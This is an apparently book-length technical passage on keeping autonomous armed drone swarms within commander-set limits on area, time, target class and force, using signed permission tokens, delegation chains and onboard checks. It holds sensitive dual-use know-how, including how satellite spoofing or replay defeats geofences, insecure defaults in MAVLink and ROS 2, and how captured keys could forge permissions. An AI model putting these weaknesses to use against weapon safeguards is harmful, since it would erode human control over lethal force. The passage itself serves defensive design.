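All of this assumes that the vehicle's calculated position is correct. Satellite navigation relies on timing signals from satellites about 20,000 km away, and these are very faint when they arrive. The format of the civil signals is public, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them at higher power. The receiver then calculates a false position with no sign of trouble. Jamming, by contrast, leaves the vehicle without a position, which it can detect.

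A false position defeats the area limit completely, even when the permission is genuine and its signature verifies, because the polygon test works correctly but on the wrong position. If an enemy shifts the calculated position 3 km to the east, the vehicle will stay inside a polygon 3 km west of the one its commander drew.

The European Union's Galileo satellites offer a partial defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which the EU declared operational in July 2025. Each satellite sends a short authentication tag with its navigation data and broadcasts the key for that tag about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the tag and checks it once the key arrives. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. To check that the key is genuine, the receiver hashes it repeatedly until it reaches an earlier key in the same chain.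 A public-key signature authenticates the start of the chain. Every receiver can therefore use message authentication codes without holding a secret that someone could extract from a captured vehicle.

OSNMA requires the receiver to already know the time to within about 30 seconds, or a forger could pass off a used key as a fresh one. A more serious limit is that OSNMA protects the data in the signal, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to work out its position. Somebody can still mislead the receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. Encrypted military signals, such as GPS M-code, stop outsiders from inventing a signal but are also vulnerable to this attack.

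The vehicle therefore needs a position check that doesn't depend on satellites. Its accelerometers and gyroscopes can expose a sudden jump, though they drift too much to catch a slow one. A camera can compare the ground with stored images, as the drones at Zaporizhzhia apparently did, but this works poorly over open water. A swarm can also compare positions between vehicles. A single false transmitter tends to give every receiver in range the same position, so if twelve vehicles all calculate that they are in one place while their radios measure kilometres between them, something is wrong. When the sources disagree by more than the margin allows, the software should treat the position as unknown, and for any use of force it must treat an unknown position as outside the permitted area.

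### Time

A time limit has a start and an end, both in the same stated time zone. It depends on the vehicle's clock, which is the most accurate instrument on board. An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 20 parts per million, which is 86,400 s × 0.00002 = 1.7 s over a day, or about a tenth of a second over a 90-minute mission. Two vehicles whose clocks err by this much in opposite directions would be 3.5 s apart after a day.

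Clock drift therefore rarely causes a time limit to fail. More often, somebody sets the clock wrongly, enters local time in a field meant for UTC, or restarts a vehicle whose clock then begins from a factory date. Many vehicles also take their time from navigation satellites, so a false signal that shifts a vehicle's calculated position can also set its clock back and make an expired permission appear valid.

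A simple protection is to give the permission both a closing time and a maximum duration, and to end it at whichever comes first. The vehicle counts the duration from launch on a timer that nothing outside can adjust. The software should also refuse to set its clock backwards in flight. A clock inside a captured vehicle needs physical protection as well, which belongs with the discussion of capture.

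The designer still has to decide what must happen before the window closes. If a missile takes 40 s to reach its target and has to hit before the permission ends at 14:00:00, the latest firing time is 13:59:20, minus an allowance for clock error. An aircraft cannot simply stop when its permission to navigate ends, so its permission to return and land has to outlast its permission to search.

### What happened to area and time limits on civil drones

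Civil regulators and manufacturers have already tried limits on area and time on a large scale. Under rules that took effect in December 2018, India required all but the smallest civil drones to follow a scheme called "no permission, no take-off". The operator applied through a government website, Digital Sky, and received a digitally signed file that identified the drone and specified a polygon, a maximum height, and start and end times. The drone checked the signature and kept its motors off if it was outside the polygon or the time window. The file also had fields for the flight's purpose and payload, but the operator only declared these, since a flight controller has no good way to verify what a flight is for.

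The scheme was demanding for manufacturers, who had to build the check into each model. India's Drone Rules of August 2021 dropped it as a general condition of flying and let drones fly in large areas without prior permission. The rules moved "no permission, no take-off" to a list of safety features that the government could require later with at least six months' notice.

For years DJI, the largest maker of civil drones, blocked its drones from taking off in zones it had marked around places such as airports. It removed that block in the United States in January 2025, after making similar changes in several European countries in 2024. Pilots now see a warning that they can dismiss. DJI reasoned that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight, and that American authorities had gained other tools, including a rule that drones broadcast their identity.

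The polygon test works. Both retreats happened because the Indian government, which had demanded one limit, and DJI, which controlled the software for the other, changed their minds. DJI's case is more worrying for a weapon, because a manufacturer's update was enough to turn a hard stop into advice on aircraft that people already owned. Whoever can update the software that enforces an area limit can remove the limit, so that power must belong to someone entitled to grant the permission.

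### Target class

The third limit, target class, is the hardest because the vehicle never observes what an object is and has only a classifier's output. If the permission names a class such as "missile launcher", the software only has to check whether the label assigned to the object is in the permitted list. The vehicle therefore enforces the commander's limit on objects as a limit on labels.

How far apart the two are depends heavily on how rare the real objects are. Suppose a classifier detects 95 per cent of launchers and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of everything else, and suppose 1 object in 200 is a launcher. All of these figures are illustrative. In an area with 2,000 objects:

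| | Number present | Labelled "launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 10 | 9.5 |
| Everything else | 1,990 | 19.9 |
| Total | 2,000 | 29.4 |

Of the 29.4 objects labelled "launcher", 9.5 are launchers, or about 32 per cent, even though the classifier is right about 99 per cent of the time overall. A permission to engage anything with that label would mostly apply to trucks, cranes and fuel tankers.

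The same classifier's "launcher" labels are much more reliable where launchers are common. If 1 object in 20 is a launcher, about 83 per cent of those labels are correct. So the target-class limit can't be judged apart from the area. If a commander extends the polygon from a military base to the town beside it, where launchers are rarer, a "launcher" label becomes less reliable even though the class field in the permission hasn't changed.

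One way engineers can improve the figure is to raise the threshold at which the software assigns the label. If this cuts detection to 80 per cent and false alarms to 0.1 per cent, about 80 per cent of labels in the original area will be correct. But the software will then miss one launcher in five instead of one in twenty.

A second look helps only if it brings new information. In an illustrative case, two looks with independent errors would cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and about 98 per cent of the objects labelled as launchers twice would be launchers. But a crane that resembles a launcher to one camera will probably still resemble one ten seconds later, and to the same classifier on a neighbouring vehicle. If the second look repeats the first look's mistakes, the share that are launchers stays near 32 per cent. A different kind of sensor or a person with other intelligence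 would add more information than ten extra frames of video.

The confidence score beside the label doesn't solve the problem either. A score of 0.95 often doesn't mean a 95% chance that the label is correct. Engineers need to test scores against real outcomes before anyone reads them as probabilities, and the results hold only for conditions like those of the test.

The limits of classifiers strengthen the case for the ICRC's proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military whoever is near it, and its appearance is at least evidence of that. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A classifier could not detect the change, because the bus looks the same in both uses. A machine-checkable permission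 should therefore not include a class such as "vehicle used by the enemy". It can include "tank", although that label does not show whether the crew is surrendering.

In the United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair distinguishes a class of targets, within which the system decides what to engage, from a specific group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses within a class still fits the expert group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon. Specific targets suggest a better kind of limit, which is also much easier for a designer to check. If staff have located a launcher, the permission can give its coordinates and allow engagement only within 50 m of them. Suppose that circle contains the launcher and four other objects. With the first classifier, the chance that an object labelled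 as the launcher is the launcher rises to about 96 per cent (illustrative). Identification now depends mainly on position, which the vehicle measures more reliably than it labels objects, and on the people who located the launcher. This limit fails if the launcher has driven away and something similar has parked there.

Whichever form the commander uses, the permission should identify the classifier, its list of classes and its threshold by including a digest of each file. If any of these files later changes, for example to lower the threshold, the digests no longer match, and the vehicle refuses to engage until it receives a new permission.

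### Force

The limit on force uses an ordered scale, so the software can compare the level a command needs with the highest level the permission allows. A scale for a small armed swarm might have five steps.

| Force level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect on the target | Observe and report |
| 1 | Warning | Sound a siren or shine a light |
| 2 | Interference | Jam the radio link of a hostile drone |
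| 3 | Force against equipment | Shoot down an uncrewed aircraft |
| 4 | Lethal force | Fire on a crewed vehicle |

For the limit on force, engineers assign a level to each command in advance, and the vehicle's software looks it up without measuring anything. The limit fails when a command's effect is worse than its assigned level. Stopping a boat's engine is force against equipment in a harbour, but in a storm it may drown the crew. A bright light used to warn a sentry is dangerous to someone driving along a cliff. The safest convention is to assign each command the level of the most serious effect that the designers can reasonably foresee, although this will make some useful low-level tools harder to permit.

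Some commands do no harm themselves but help a weapon do harm. A laser designator puts an invisible spot on an object so that a missile launched from elsewhere can home in on it. Switching on the laser should have the same level as the weapon it guides, even though its own effect on the object is level 0. Otherwise, a swarm limited to observing could direct a strike.

A level alone doesn't limit the scale of an operation, so the permission also needs a cap on the number of uses, which corresponds to the engagements counted in the GGE on LAWS draft. It must also define a use, because a burst of twenty rounds could count as one or twenty, and two missiles fired at the same truck could count as one or two. For a machine, the simplest unit is one release command, with a stated maximum amount of ammunition per command.

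The vehicle should record its reduced allowance in permanent memory before it fires. If it fires first and its computer restarts before recording the change, the computer will load the old number and the vehicle can fire again. If it records the change first, a restart may waste one permitted use, which is the better error. When several vehicles share one cap, each might use the same allowance, so the process for issuing permissions has to prevent this.

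### Checking the whole order before launch

Limits on area, time, target class and force can each be sensible and still combine into an impossible or incomplete order. Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on this problem under the name Ethical Control. They write a mission for an uncrewed vehicle in a formal language, with a fixed vocabulary and grammar, that both a commander and a computer can read.

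The order divides the mission into goals, such as "search this area" or "report this contact", and attaches constraints to them, which can include getting a person's permission first. Each goal can end in success, in failure or in an exception because a constraint would be broken. For each ending, the order must name the next goal or end the mission. A mission with ten goals has thirty such endings, and a program can examine them all before launch.

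The most important properties of an order are completeness and consistency. An order is complete if the vehicle has an instruction for every way a task can end, and consistent if its parts do not contradict each other. Completeness is particularly valuable for keeping search and engagement apart, because onboard software might choose an action itself where an instruction is missing. If an order covers "object found" and "nothing found" but not "object found and radio link lost", reviewers want to find that gap before the mission.

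A program can catch conflicts between the four limits in the same way. It can reject an order that sends a vehicle to a point at 12:00 when its permission ends at 11:30, or one with a minimum height above the maximum. It can also reject a corridor narrower than twice the turning margin, and any goal that requires force level 3 when the permission allows only level 0.

These checks cover only the order, not the conditions in which the vehicle carries it out. A complete and consistent order can still lead the vehicle to fire on an object that the classifier has mislabelled. A rule requiring human permission before force is also only as reliable as the component that enforces it in flight. The formal checks are still worth having because they remove a class of mistakes with little effort before any vehicle leaves the ground.

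### A permission for twelve vehicles

A complete example with invented values makes the limits easiest to judge, and the later stages of the design use it too. Twelve small aircraft are to search a coastal strip 10 km long and 4 km wide for 90 minutes. The launch point lies inside the strip. Vehicles 11 and 12 carry weapons because the commander may want them later, but nobody has permission to use force on this mission.

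| Field | Value | What the vehicle compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Permission number | 0417, version 1 | Permissions it has already received |
| Issued by | The commander, by name and post | The certificate for the signing key |
| Issued to | Vehicles 1 to 12, by serial number | Its own serial number |
| Actions | Navigate, sense, classify, track, report to the ground station | The type of each command |
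| Area | Four corners, 10 km by 4 km, by latitude and longitude | Its position, checked against a second source |
| Height | 50 to 150 m above mean sea level, except within 200 m of the launch point for take-off and landing | Its height, converted to the same reference |
| Boundary margin | 65 m, or 107 m with wind up to 10 m/s | Its distance from the nearest side |
| Search window | 10:00:00 to 11:30:00 UTC, with the date, and at most 90 minutes from launch | Its clock and its launch timer |
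| Return window | Until 11:50:00 UTC, to fly to the launch point and land | Its clock |
| Classes to report | Small boat, truck, missile launcher | The classifier's label |
| Classes it may engage | None | The classifier's label |
| Highest force level | 0 | The level assigned to each command |
| Uses of force | 0 | Its stored count |
| Force in self-defence | No | The reason given with a command |
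| Software | Digests of the flight program, classifier, class list and threshold | Digests of the files on board |
| Anything else | Refused | Every command that matches no field above |

The two lists of classes are separate because a single field called "target class" with "missile launcher" in it could mean that the swarm should look for launchers or that it may attack them. The engineer who reads the field may not be the one who wrote it.

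The last row, which lists the permitted actions, sets most of the limits. Arming a weapon isn't listed, so vehicle 12 will not arm, even though arming by itself harms nobody. Sending a track to an artillery battery isn't listed either. The swarm may report a launcher to its own ground station, where a person can decide whether to pass it on, but it cannot nominate the launcher to a unit that could fire.

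Default refusal is easy to implement incorrectly. Some programs read an empty list as "no restriction", so "None" in the engagement row would allow every class. Others fill in a standard value when a field is absent, and that value may be permissive. Zeros are therefore written out in the permission, and a vehicle rejects the whole document if any required field is missing. It must also reject a document with an unrecognised field, since that field may be a limit that only newer software can interpret.

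The numbers are worth checking before anyone signs, even at force level zero. If each aircraft sees a band 200 m wide, covering the strip once takes 200 km of flying. Twelve aircraft at 20 m/s can do that in about 14 minutes, ignoring turns and overlap. Ninety minutes therefore allows about six passes, which is reasonable if boats may arrive during the morning but far too long if the commander only wants to know what is there now. The 20-minute return window is long enough, with little to spare, because the longest straight flight home is about 10.8 km, which takes 9 minutes in still air and 18 minutes against a 10 m/s headwind.

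## Issuing permission tokens and narrowing them down the chain of command

The permission for the twelve aircraft restrains them only if each aircraft can check that someone entitled to grant it did so. Several commanders are usually involved, and any of them may want to pass on less authority than they received. They pass it on as a permission token, a cryptographically protected record of who may do what, where, when, to which target class and with how much force. A commander narrows the token by adding limits before passing it on, and can never remove any. The aircraft at the end of the chain has to check the token alone, because it may be out of contact with everyone who signed it.

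### What present links check

Many small drones exchange commands and telemetry in a format called MAVLink. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional 13-byte addition to each message, containing a link number, a timestamp and a 48-bit signature. Despite its name, the signature works like a message authentication code. Both ends hold the same 32-byte secret, and the sender hashes the secret together with the message and keeps the first 48 bits. The receiver discards a message if its timestamp is older than the last one in the same stream or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock, which stops most replays. A matching signature doesn't establish which commands the sender is allowed to give, so a laptop that only needs to read battery levels can use the same secret to change a vehicle's course or open a release mechanism.

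Even this check is often switched off. According to *MAVLink Message Signing*, a guide for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, signing is disabled by default, and an autopilot with no stored key accepts every message whatever the setting. PX4 also always accepts unsigned messages about radio status, nearby air traffic and collision warnings. These exceptions are sensible for a delivery drone, but a reviewer of an armed vehicle should trace what those three inputs can trigger.

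ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software, comes closer to separating a sender's identity from its rights. Each protected program, or group of programs, has a certificate that establishes its name and a separate signed file that lists its permissions. ROS 2 ties the file to the authenticated name, so one program can't use another's. The sample file in ROS 2's *Setting access controls* lists the topics, or named message channels, on which a program may send and receive between two dates, and denies everything else. RTI's *DDS Security in ROS2* (2018), a talk from a maker of the underlying communication software, shows that a file can also restrict the labels a program attaches to its data.

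Once enabled, ROS 2's access control provides real authorisation and refuses access by default, but it grants permission by topic, and a topic can carry more than one kind of order. If "go to this point" and "arm" share a topic, a program with permission to send one can send the other. Designers using ROS 2 should therefore give weapon commands their own topic. ROS 2 also allows separate authorities to sign identities and permissions, but according to its documentation, the same certificate is often used for both. Security is off by default, and even when it is turned on, the default settings let a program with a faulty security configuration start without any protection.

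NATO's STANAG 4586, a standard for the control stations of uncrewed aircraft, sorts control into levels. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* lists five. At Level 1 a station receives data from the aircraft's payload indirectly, and at Level 2 it receives the data directly. Level 3 adds control of the payload, Level 4 covers control of the aircraft except for launch and recovery, and Level 5 adds launch and recovery. According to a NATO draft of the third edition, Levels 3 to 5 assume that a unit other than the aircraft's owner may operate it or its payload, which is close to the situation in a shared swarm.

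The levels don't divide control in a useful way for weapons, though. An earlier edition, NATO (2004), counts stores, including weapons, as payloads, so Level 3 might mean pointing a camera or controlling a missile. A level also doesn't specify an area, time or target class, so two stations with the same level could need very different permissions.

Much of the research on swarm security is about who may join. In *Group Authentication for Drone Swarms* (Aydin, Kurt and colleagues, 2021), a few "guard" drones check each newcomer. Every legitimate drone holds one point on a secret polynomial. The guards combine values derived from their own points with one from the newcomer, and if the newcomer's value is genuine, the total equals a known public value. Based on the paper's simulated timings, a check that needs six points would take about 7 ms, against 22 ms through a 5G network. A guard then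 sends the newcomer the group's shared key. *Authentication and Handover Challenges and Methods for Drone Swarms* (Aydin, Kurt and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to swarms that move between base stations. A camera drone and an armed drone that pass the check receive the same key, and neither scheme records what each drone may do.

### Macaroons: limits that anyone can add

Cloud services had a similar problem with files. A user who may read and write a whole folder might want to let a colleague read one picture in it, for an hour, without asking the storage company for a new credential. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It uses HMAC, a common way to build a message authentication code from a hash function, and works as follows:

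1. The issuer chooses a secret root key *K* and an identifier for the token, and computes a first code, *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier).
2. To add a limit, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one: *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, limit 1), then *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, limit 2), and so on.
3. The holder passes on the identifier, the limits in readable form and only the last code.
4. The verifier, who has *K*, recomputes the whole chain. If the last code matches, it checks that the request satisfies every limit.

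Suppose a mission commander holds a token limited to the coastal strip, with code *s*₁. He adds "until 11:30" and sends the result, with code *s*₂, to vehicle 7. The vehicle can add "northern half only" before it passes the token to a neighbour, but it can't remove the time limit. To do that it would need *s*₁, and nobody knows a practical way to compute *s*₁ from *s*₂.

The method is fast and compact. On the paper's test server, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. The final code can be as short as 16 bytes. But the design has four weaknesses when used for a weapon.

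The most serious weakness is that anyone who can verify a token with *K* can also create one. Birgisson and colleagues point out that the holder of the root key can alter any limit, so the issuer can't share it widely. If all twelve aircraft shared *K*, an enemy who captured one could write permissions to fire for the rest. Even if each vehicle had a separate key, software on vehicle 12 that could read that vehicle's key could write itself a permission with no enemy involved, which the token should prevent.

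Commanders in the middle of the chain also can't verify a macaroon, because they don't have *K*. A mission commander who receives one from brigade can't tell whether it is genuine until a vehicle accepts or refuses it.

A macaroon starts with broad authority and each limit removes some of it, so if someone forgets a limit, the token keeps that authority. In the paper's example, a storage service that has only ever allowed reading adds a "delete" command, which older tokens might not exclude. The paper's remedy is to deny the new command unless a later token allows it. In a swarm, an ordinary software update might add an "arm" command. Permission 0417 avoids this problem because it allows only the actions it lists.

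Anyone who holds a basic macaroon can use it. Someone who intercepts the version with code *s*₁ on its way to the mission commander can use its wider permissions, even if the commander later adds limits to his own copy.

A buyer also can't simply write a contract that requires macaroons to conform to a standard. Madden (2024) notes in *Macaroons*, a talk to a cybersecurity group, that none exists. Macaroons are still a good choice where the same machine issues and checks the tokens, such as a ground server that controls who may watch the swarm's video.

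### Signed chains: checking without being able to issue

Public-key signatures remove the worst of these weaknesses because a key that verifies signatures can't create them. SPKI/SDSI, a certificate scheme from the 1990s, passed on authority this way before macaroons existed, and Birgisson and colleagues describe how to follow the macaroon pattern with public keys.

Each link in the chain is a record with four parts: the limits, the recipient's public key, a digest of the previous link, and the issuer's signature over all of these. Suppose the force commander gives authority to a brigade, the brigade gives part of it to a mission commander, and he gives part of that to vehicle 12. The vehicle then makes these checks:

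1. It verifies link 1 with the force commander's public key, which the ground crew loaded before launch.
2. It takes the brigade's public key from link 1 and uses it to verify link 2.
3. It takes the mission commander's public key from link 2 and uses it to verify link 3.
4. It confirms that links 2 and 3 each contain the digest of the link before, and that link 3 names its own public key.
5. It checks the requested action against the limits in all three links.

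The digest prevents anyone from moving a link from one grant to another. The mission commander might hold two grants from the brigade, one for today's search and one for a strike elsewhere, both naming the same public key. Without the digest, somebody could detach his link to vehicle 12 from the search grant and attach it to the strike grant, and every signature would still verify.

A captor who extracts vehicle 12's private key can pass on at most part of the vehicle's existing permissions, and only if its token allows delegation.

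The vehicle also needs every link in the chain. Birgisson and colleagues note that some older systems search a shared store of certificates for a valid chain, and that for SPKI/SDSI the search time can grow with the cube of the store's size. A vehicle out of contact has no store to search, so the token should carry its entire chain. This makes the token bigger, but the extra size is worthwhile for an armed swarm because a vehicle that can create its own permissions has no effective limit on them.

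### The intersection rule

Call *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ the sets of acts that the three links allow, where an act is a particular action at a particular place and time, against a particular class of target and at a particular force level. The authority that reaches the vehicle is the set of acts that all three allow:

*E* = *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ *L*₃

Adding a link can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A child link's area, time window, actions and target classes must lie inside the parent's, and its force level and number of uses must not exceed the parent's. In Madden's talk, a token's effective expiry is the earliest in the chain. For a few limits, a lower figure permits more, so a child link may raise the boundary margin or the classifier's confidence threshold but must not lower either.

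The comparisons of areas and target classes can both go wrong. For areas, a program might check only that every corner of the new polygon lies inside the old one. If the brigade cut a notch out of its area to exclude a hospital, the new polygon could pass this check and still cover the hospital. The vehicle avoids this by testing its position, and any expected point of impact, against every polygon in the chain. For target classes, two links that both list "missile launcher" may refer to different versions of the classifier's class list, so the vehicle should refuse the token unless the links contain the same digest of that list.

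The designer also has to choose what the vehicle does when a child link grants more than its parent. Rejecting the whole token and keeping only the overlap are equally safe, but rejection is better before launch, when people can still correct the token. If the vehicle silently trims an area, the mission commander may expect a search of ground that no aircraft will visit.

### From the force commander to vehicle 12

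The table shows how permission 0417 might have reached vehicle 12, one of the two armed aircraft. The values in the first two links are invented.

| Field | Link 1: force commander to brigade | Link 2: brigade to mission commander | Link 3: mission commander to vehicle 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Navigate, sense, classify, track, report, nominate, engage | Navigate, sense, classify, track, report | Navigate, sense, classify, track, report |
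| Area | Coastal sector, 60 km by 20 km | 25 km by 8 km | Strip, 10 km by 4 km |
| Time | Seven days | 06:00 to 18:00 today | 10:00 to 11:30, and until 11:50 to return |
| Classes it may engage | Missile launcher | None | None |
| Highest force level | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses of force | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| May pass it on | Yes | Yes, to the twelve vehicles | No |

The mission commander signs twelve versions of link 3, one for each vehicle's key. The brigade has kept engagement authority for itself.

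At 10:42 vehicle 12's classifier labels an object on the coast road as a missile launcher. A faulty task allocator responds by sending the vehicle an "arm" command with token 0417 attached. The enforcement gate verifies all three signatures and both digests. It also confirms that the token names vehicle 12's key, the time is inside the window, and the aircraft is inside all three areas. Then it checks whether every link allows arming. Link 1 allows engagement, which includes arming, but links 2 and 3 don't, and the token as a whole covers only searching. The gate therefore refuses the command and records link 2 as the first link that lacks the permission.

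The mission commander now sees the launcher on his screen and wants to attack it. He signs a replacement for link 3 that adds "engage missile launcher, force level 4, one use". His signature verifies as well, but the brigade gave him force level 0, so the vehicle rejects the replacement and continues searching under the original token. To attack, he has to ask the brigade. The properly signed order that the captain in the sensor cell sent vehicle 12 without authority would fail one step earlier because no link names her key.

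### What the signatures cost on a slow radio

A large enough quantum computer could forge most current signatures, including compact ones such as Ed25519. Designers of military systems are therefore moving to algorithms that should resist such an attack but have much larger signatures. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, considers how to use these algorithms on vehicles with poor radio links. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and its performance figures are estimates for a system that nobody had yet built. Its general approach is close to the one here. Commanders sign limits before the mission, in a form modelled partly on macaroons. In one scenario, a swarm of four to eight aircraft may navigate and classify on its own but may not engage.

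For such aircraft Campbell selects ML-DSA-65, which has 3,309-byte signatures and 1,952-byte public keys. A chain of three links contains three of each:

3 × (3,309 + 1,952) = 15,783 bytes

The next table compares this with other algorithms at two data rates from Campbell's paper, 9.6 kbit/s for long-range HF radio and 256 kbit/s for a tactical link. The calculation is illustrative and leaves out the limits, digests, packet headers and lost packets.

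| Algorithm | Signature and key, bytes | Three links, bytes | At 9.6 kbit/s | At 256 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 + 32 | 288 | 0.24 s | 0.01 s |
| FN-DSA-512 | 666 + 897 | 4,689 | 3.9 s | 0.15 s |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 + 1,952 | 15,783 | 13 s | 0.5 s |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 + 32 | 23,664 | 20 s | 0.7 s |

FN-DSA looks attractive, but it was still a draft standard when Campbell wrote. It also needs high-precision arithmetic that small processors handle badly and that can leak information about the key during signing. US national security systems have less choice because their rules call for ML-DSA-87. Its signatures are about 40 per cent larger than ML-DSA-65's. An American armed swarm would probably fall under those rules.

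A half-second delay before a search is not a problem. Thirteen seconds might be acceptable for one vehicle, but twelve aircraft sharing one 9.6 kbit/s channel would need more than two and a half minutes. To shorten this, the ground crew can load links 1 and 2 by cable before launch, and the last link can carry the 32-byte digest of the vehicle's key instead of the key itself, which the vehicle already has. Sending a new permission in flight then takes 3,341 bytes, or 2.8 s for one vehicle and about 33 s for all twelve.

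Computation matters much less. Campbell cites benchmarks in which one ML-DSA-65 verification takes 1.5 million processor cycles on a small chip, or about 9 ms at 168 MHz. Even if slow memory doubles that time, the vehicle can check three links in well under a tenth of a second.

Routine reports don't need these signatures. In Campbell's scheme, ground sensors protect ordinary status messages with 32-byte authentication codes and sign only the important detections. A swarm could likewise use short codes for telemetry and full signatures for any message that grants permission.

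### One permitted engagement and two vehicles

Suppose the brigade does approve an attack and gives the mission commander a token capped at one use. He doesn't know which armed aircraft will be closer to the launcher, so he sends copies to vehicles 11 and 12. Vehicle 11 fires and reduces its stored count to zero. Vehicle 12 is behind a headland and out of radio contact, so its count is still one and it fires too. Both vehicles had valid tokens, but they carried out two attacks when the brigade had approved only one.

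The intersection rule can't enforce a cap on uses that applies to all the vehicles together. A vehicle can check its own position against an area, but to check the cap it must know how many uses the others have made. Better onboard software doesn't help while the aircraft are out of contact. Vehicle 12 has the same information whether or not vehicle 11 has fired, so it will make the same decision in both cases.

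An issuer can bind a token to one vehicle by naming that vehicle's public key in it. A token bound to vehicle 11 is useless to vehicle 12, which doesn't have the matching private key. Macaroons can do something similar with a limit that requires the holder to present a message signed with a particular private key. Binding prevents anyone without the private key from using a token that was accidentally copied or intercepted, but it doesn't stop the mission commander from issuing a second token, bound to vehicle 12, from the same allowance.

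**Dividing the allowance before launch.** With a cap of six engagements, vehicle 11 might get four and vehicle 12 two. A vehicle has no access to its neighbours' shares, so the issuing device has to keep a running total and refuse to grant a seventh engagement. It is safer still for the brigade to write each vehicle's share into its own link, because then the total doesn't depend on the mission commander's records. Dividing the allowance reduces flexibility, because if vehicle 11 crashes with four unused engagements, vehicle 12 can't use them. If a vehicle may pass part of its share to another, it must deduct that part from its own count before sending it.

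**Requiring a single-use approval.** Neither aircraft holds any uses in advance. Each must request approval, and the approver issues one numbered approval for one vehicle and one target. This lets the approver wait until the last moment to choose the vehicle, but it works only while the vehicle is in contact with the approver.

Binding should be standard. A commander who wants to allow only one engagement and expects to lose contact also has to choose the vehicle before launch. Where contact is reliable, a single-use approval is better because it leaves no unused permission on board.

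Radio retries can break any of these arrangements. If an operator gets no acknowledgement and sends the permission again, the second message must repeat the first exactly, including the token number. If the software creates a new token for each attempt, three tries could give the vehicle three uses. The vehicle must also count uses by token number, so that a repeated message doesn't reset the count.

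### Capability tokens for shared drones

*Capability-Based Multi-Tenant Access Management in Crowdsourced Drone Services* (Akram, Anaissi and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these methods to civil drones. It describes tokens for bushfire agencies that use pictures and readings from many independent drone operators. The operators keep their data on a shared cloud server, and each operator issues signed tokens that list folders and specify whether an agency may read or write to them. The tokens control access to stored data, not where a drone flies or what it releases.

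The feature most worth adopting is that each token is tied to the agency's key. The token, typically about 700 bytes, contains the agency's public key. With every request, the agency also signs a short proof containing the requested address, the time and a random number, and the server checks that the proof and the token use the same key. Someone who copies the token can't produce the proof without the agency's private key. In simulation, the prototype took 0.58 ms to create a token and 0.17 ms to check one, using Ed25519 signatures.

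The design also lets an agency bundle tokens from several operators, and the server adds up the rights. This is harmless for files, because each entry pairs one folder with the rights to it. In a swarm, adding up rights could defeat the intersection rule. Suppose one token allows a vehicle to attack launchers on an island and another allows it to search a town. If software merged them field by field, the vehicle could attack launchers in the town, which neither token permits. A vehicle can safely hold several tokens as long as the gate never mixes their fields, so a single chain must permit the whole act.

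Akram and colleagues also built a formal model in Alloy, a tool that searches every arrangement up to a chosen size for one that breaks a stated rule. They report on three properties: an agency uses only valid tokens that belong to it, servers reject forged tokens, and revoked tokens don't work. They discuss passing on a token with fewer rights only in a short passage after the model. The model could not have tested this, because its tokens have owners and are marked valid or invalid, but they have no rights to narrow.

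The evidence for the three modelled properties is also weaker than it appears. Read literally, the printed revocation rule means that no token is on any revocation list, which is true only if nobody has ever revoked one. The paper also doesn't give the size of the search. The prototype shows that bound tokens are practical for drone data, but the model gives little assurance about passing authority down a chain.

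For a swarm, the model would need at least two other rules. First, in every chain a vehicle accepts, each earlier link must permit any act the last link permits. Second, the uses held by all the vehicles under one grant must never exceed the grant's cap in total. Alloy would find the double attack by vehicles 11 and 12 in a model with only two vehicles.

### Grants wider than the job

All of this depends on people adding limits. The cryptography doesn't stop the brigade from giving the mission commander all of its permissions, or stop him from passing them all to vehicle 12. In the example, the aircraft's permissions would then cover 30 times the area and 112 times the time it needs, and would include six lethal engagements.

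People grant too much authority because they expect to lose contact, are short of time, or reuse a file that worked last week. The sample permission in the ROS 2 tutorial runs from June 2021 to May 2031. That is harmless in a tutorial, but engineers copy samples. ROS 2 also lets a designer apply one set of credentials to a single process, a robot or a whole swarm. Using one set for the whole swarm is the least work, but it gives every camera drone the same permissions as the armed drones.

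One way to find excess authority is to compare what was granted with what was used. After each mission, software can list the area the vehicles visited, the hours they flew, the actions they took and the classes they reported, and compare these with the limits in each link. If the mission commander was granted 200 km² and 12 hours a day for ten missions, but his vehicles never used more than 50 km² or 2 hours, the brigade can cut the next grant substantially (illustrative figures). An engagement permission unused for a month deserves closer review, because its holder may never have needed it.

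The comparison needs a person's judgement. A return route or an emergency landing site may go unused for ten missions because nothing went wrong, and removing it would be a mistake. A commander may also have good reason to hold some authority in reserve, but should have to state that reason when requesting the authority again.

Usage records should only be used to narrow a grant. *ROS2 Security Working Group Online Meeting* (2019), a set of notes from the ROS 2 Security Working Group, describes developers considering a tool that would watch a program run and write its access rules from what it did, as existing Linux tools do. This is convenient when nobody has properly described the program. On an armed vehicle, it would turn any mistake made during the recording into a permission. If the task allocator mistakenly sent "arm" to vehicle 12 during a practice search, the tool would write a rule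 allowing that command in later searches.

The same records should include refused commands. Several refusals at the edge of the search area may mean the permitted area is too small. Repeated "arm" commands under a search token suggest a software fault, and the reviewer should find the component that sent them before anyone considers granting wider permissions.

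## Enforcing the permission on the vehicle

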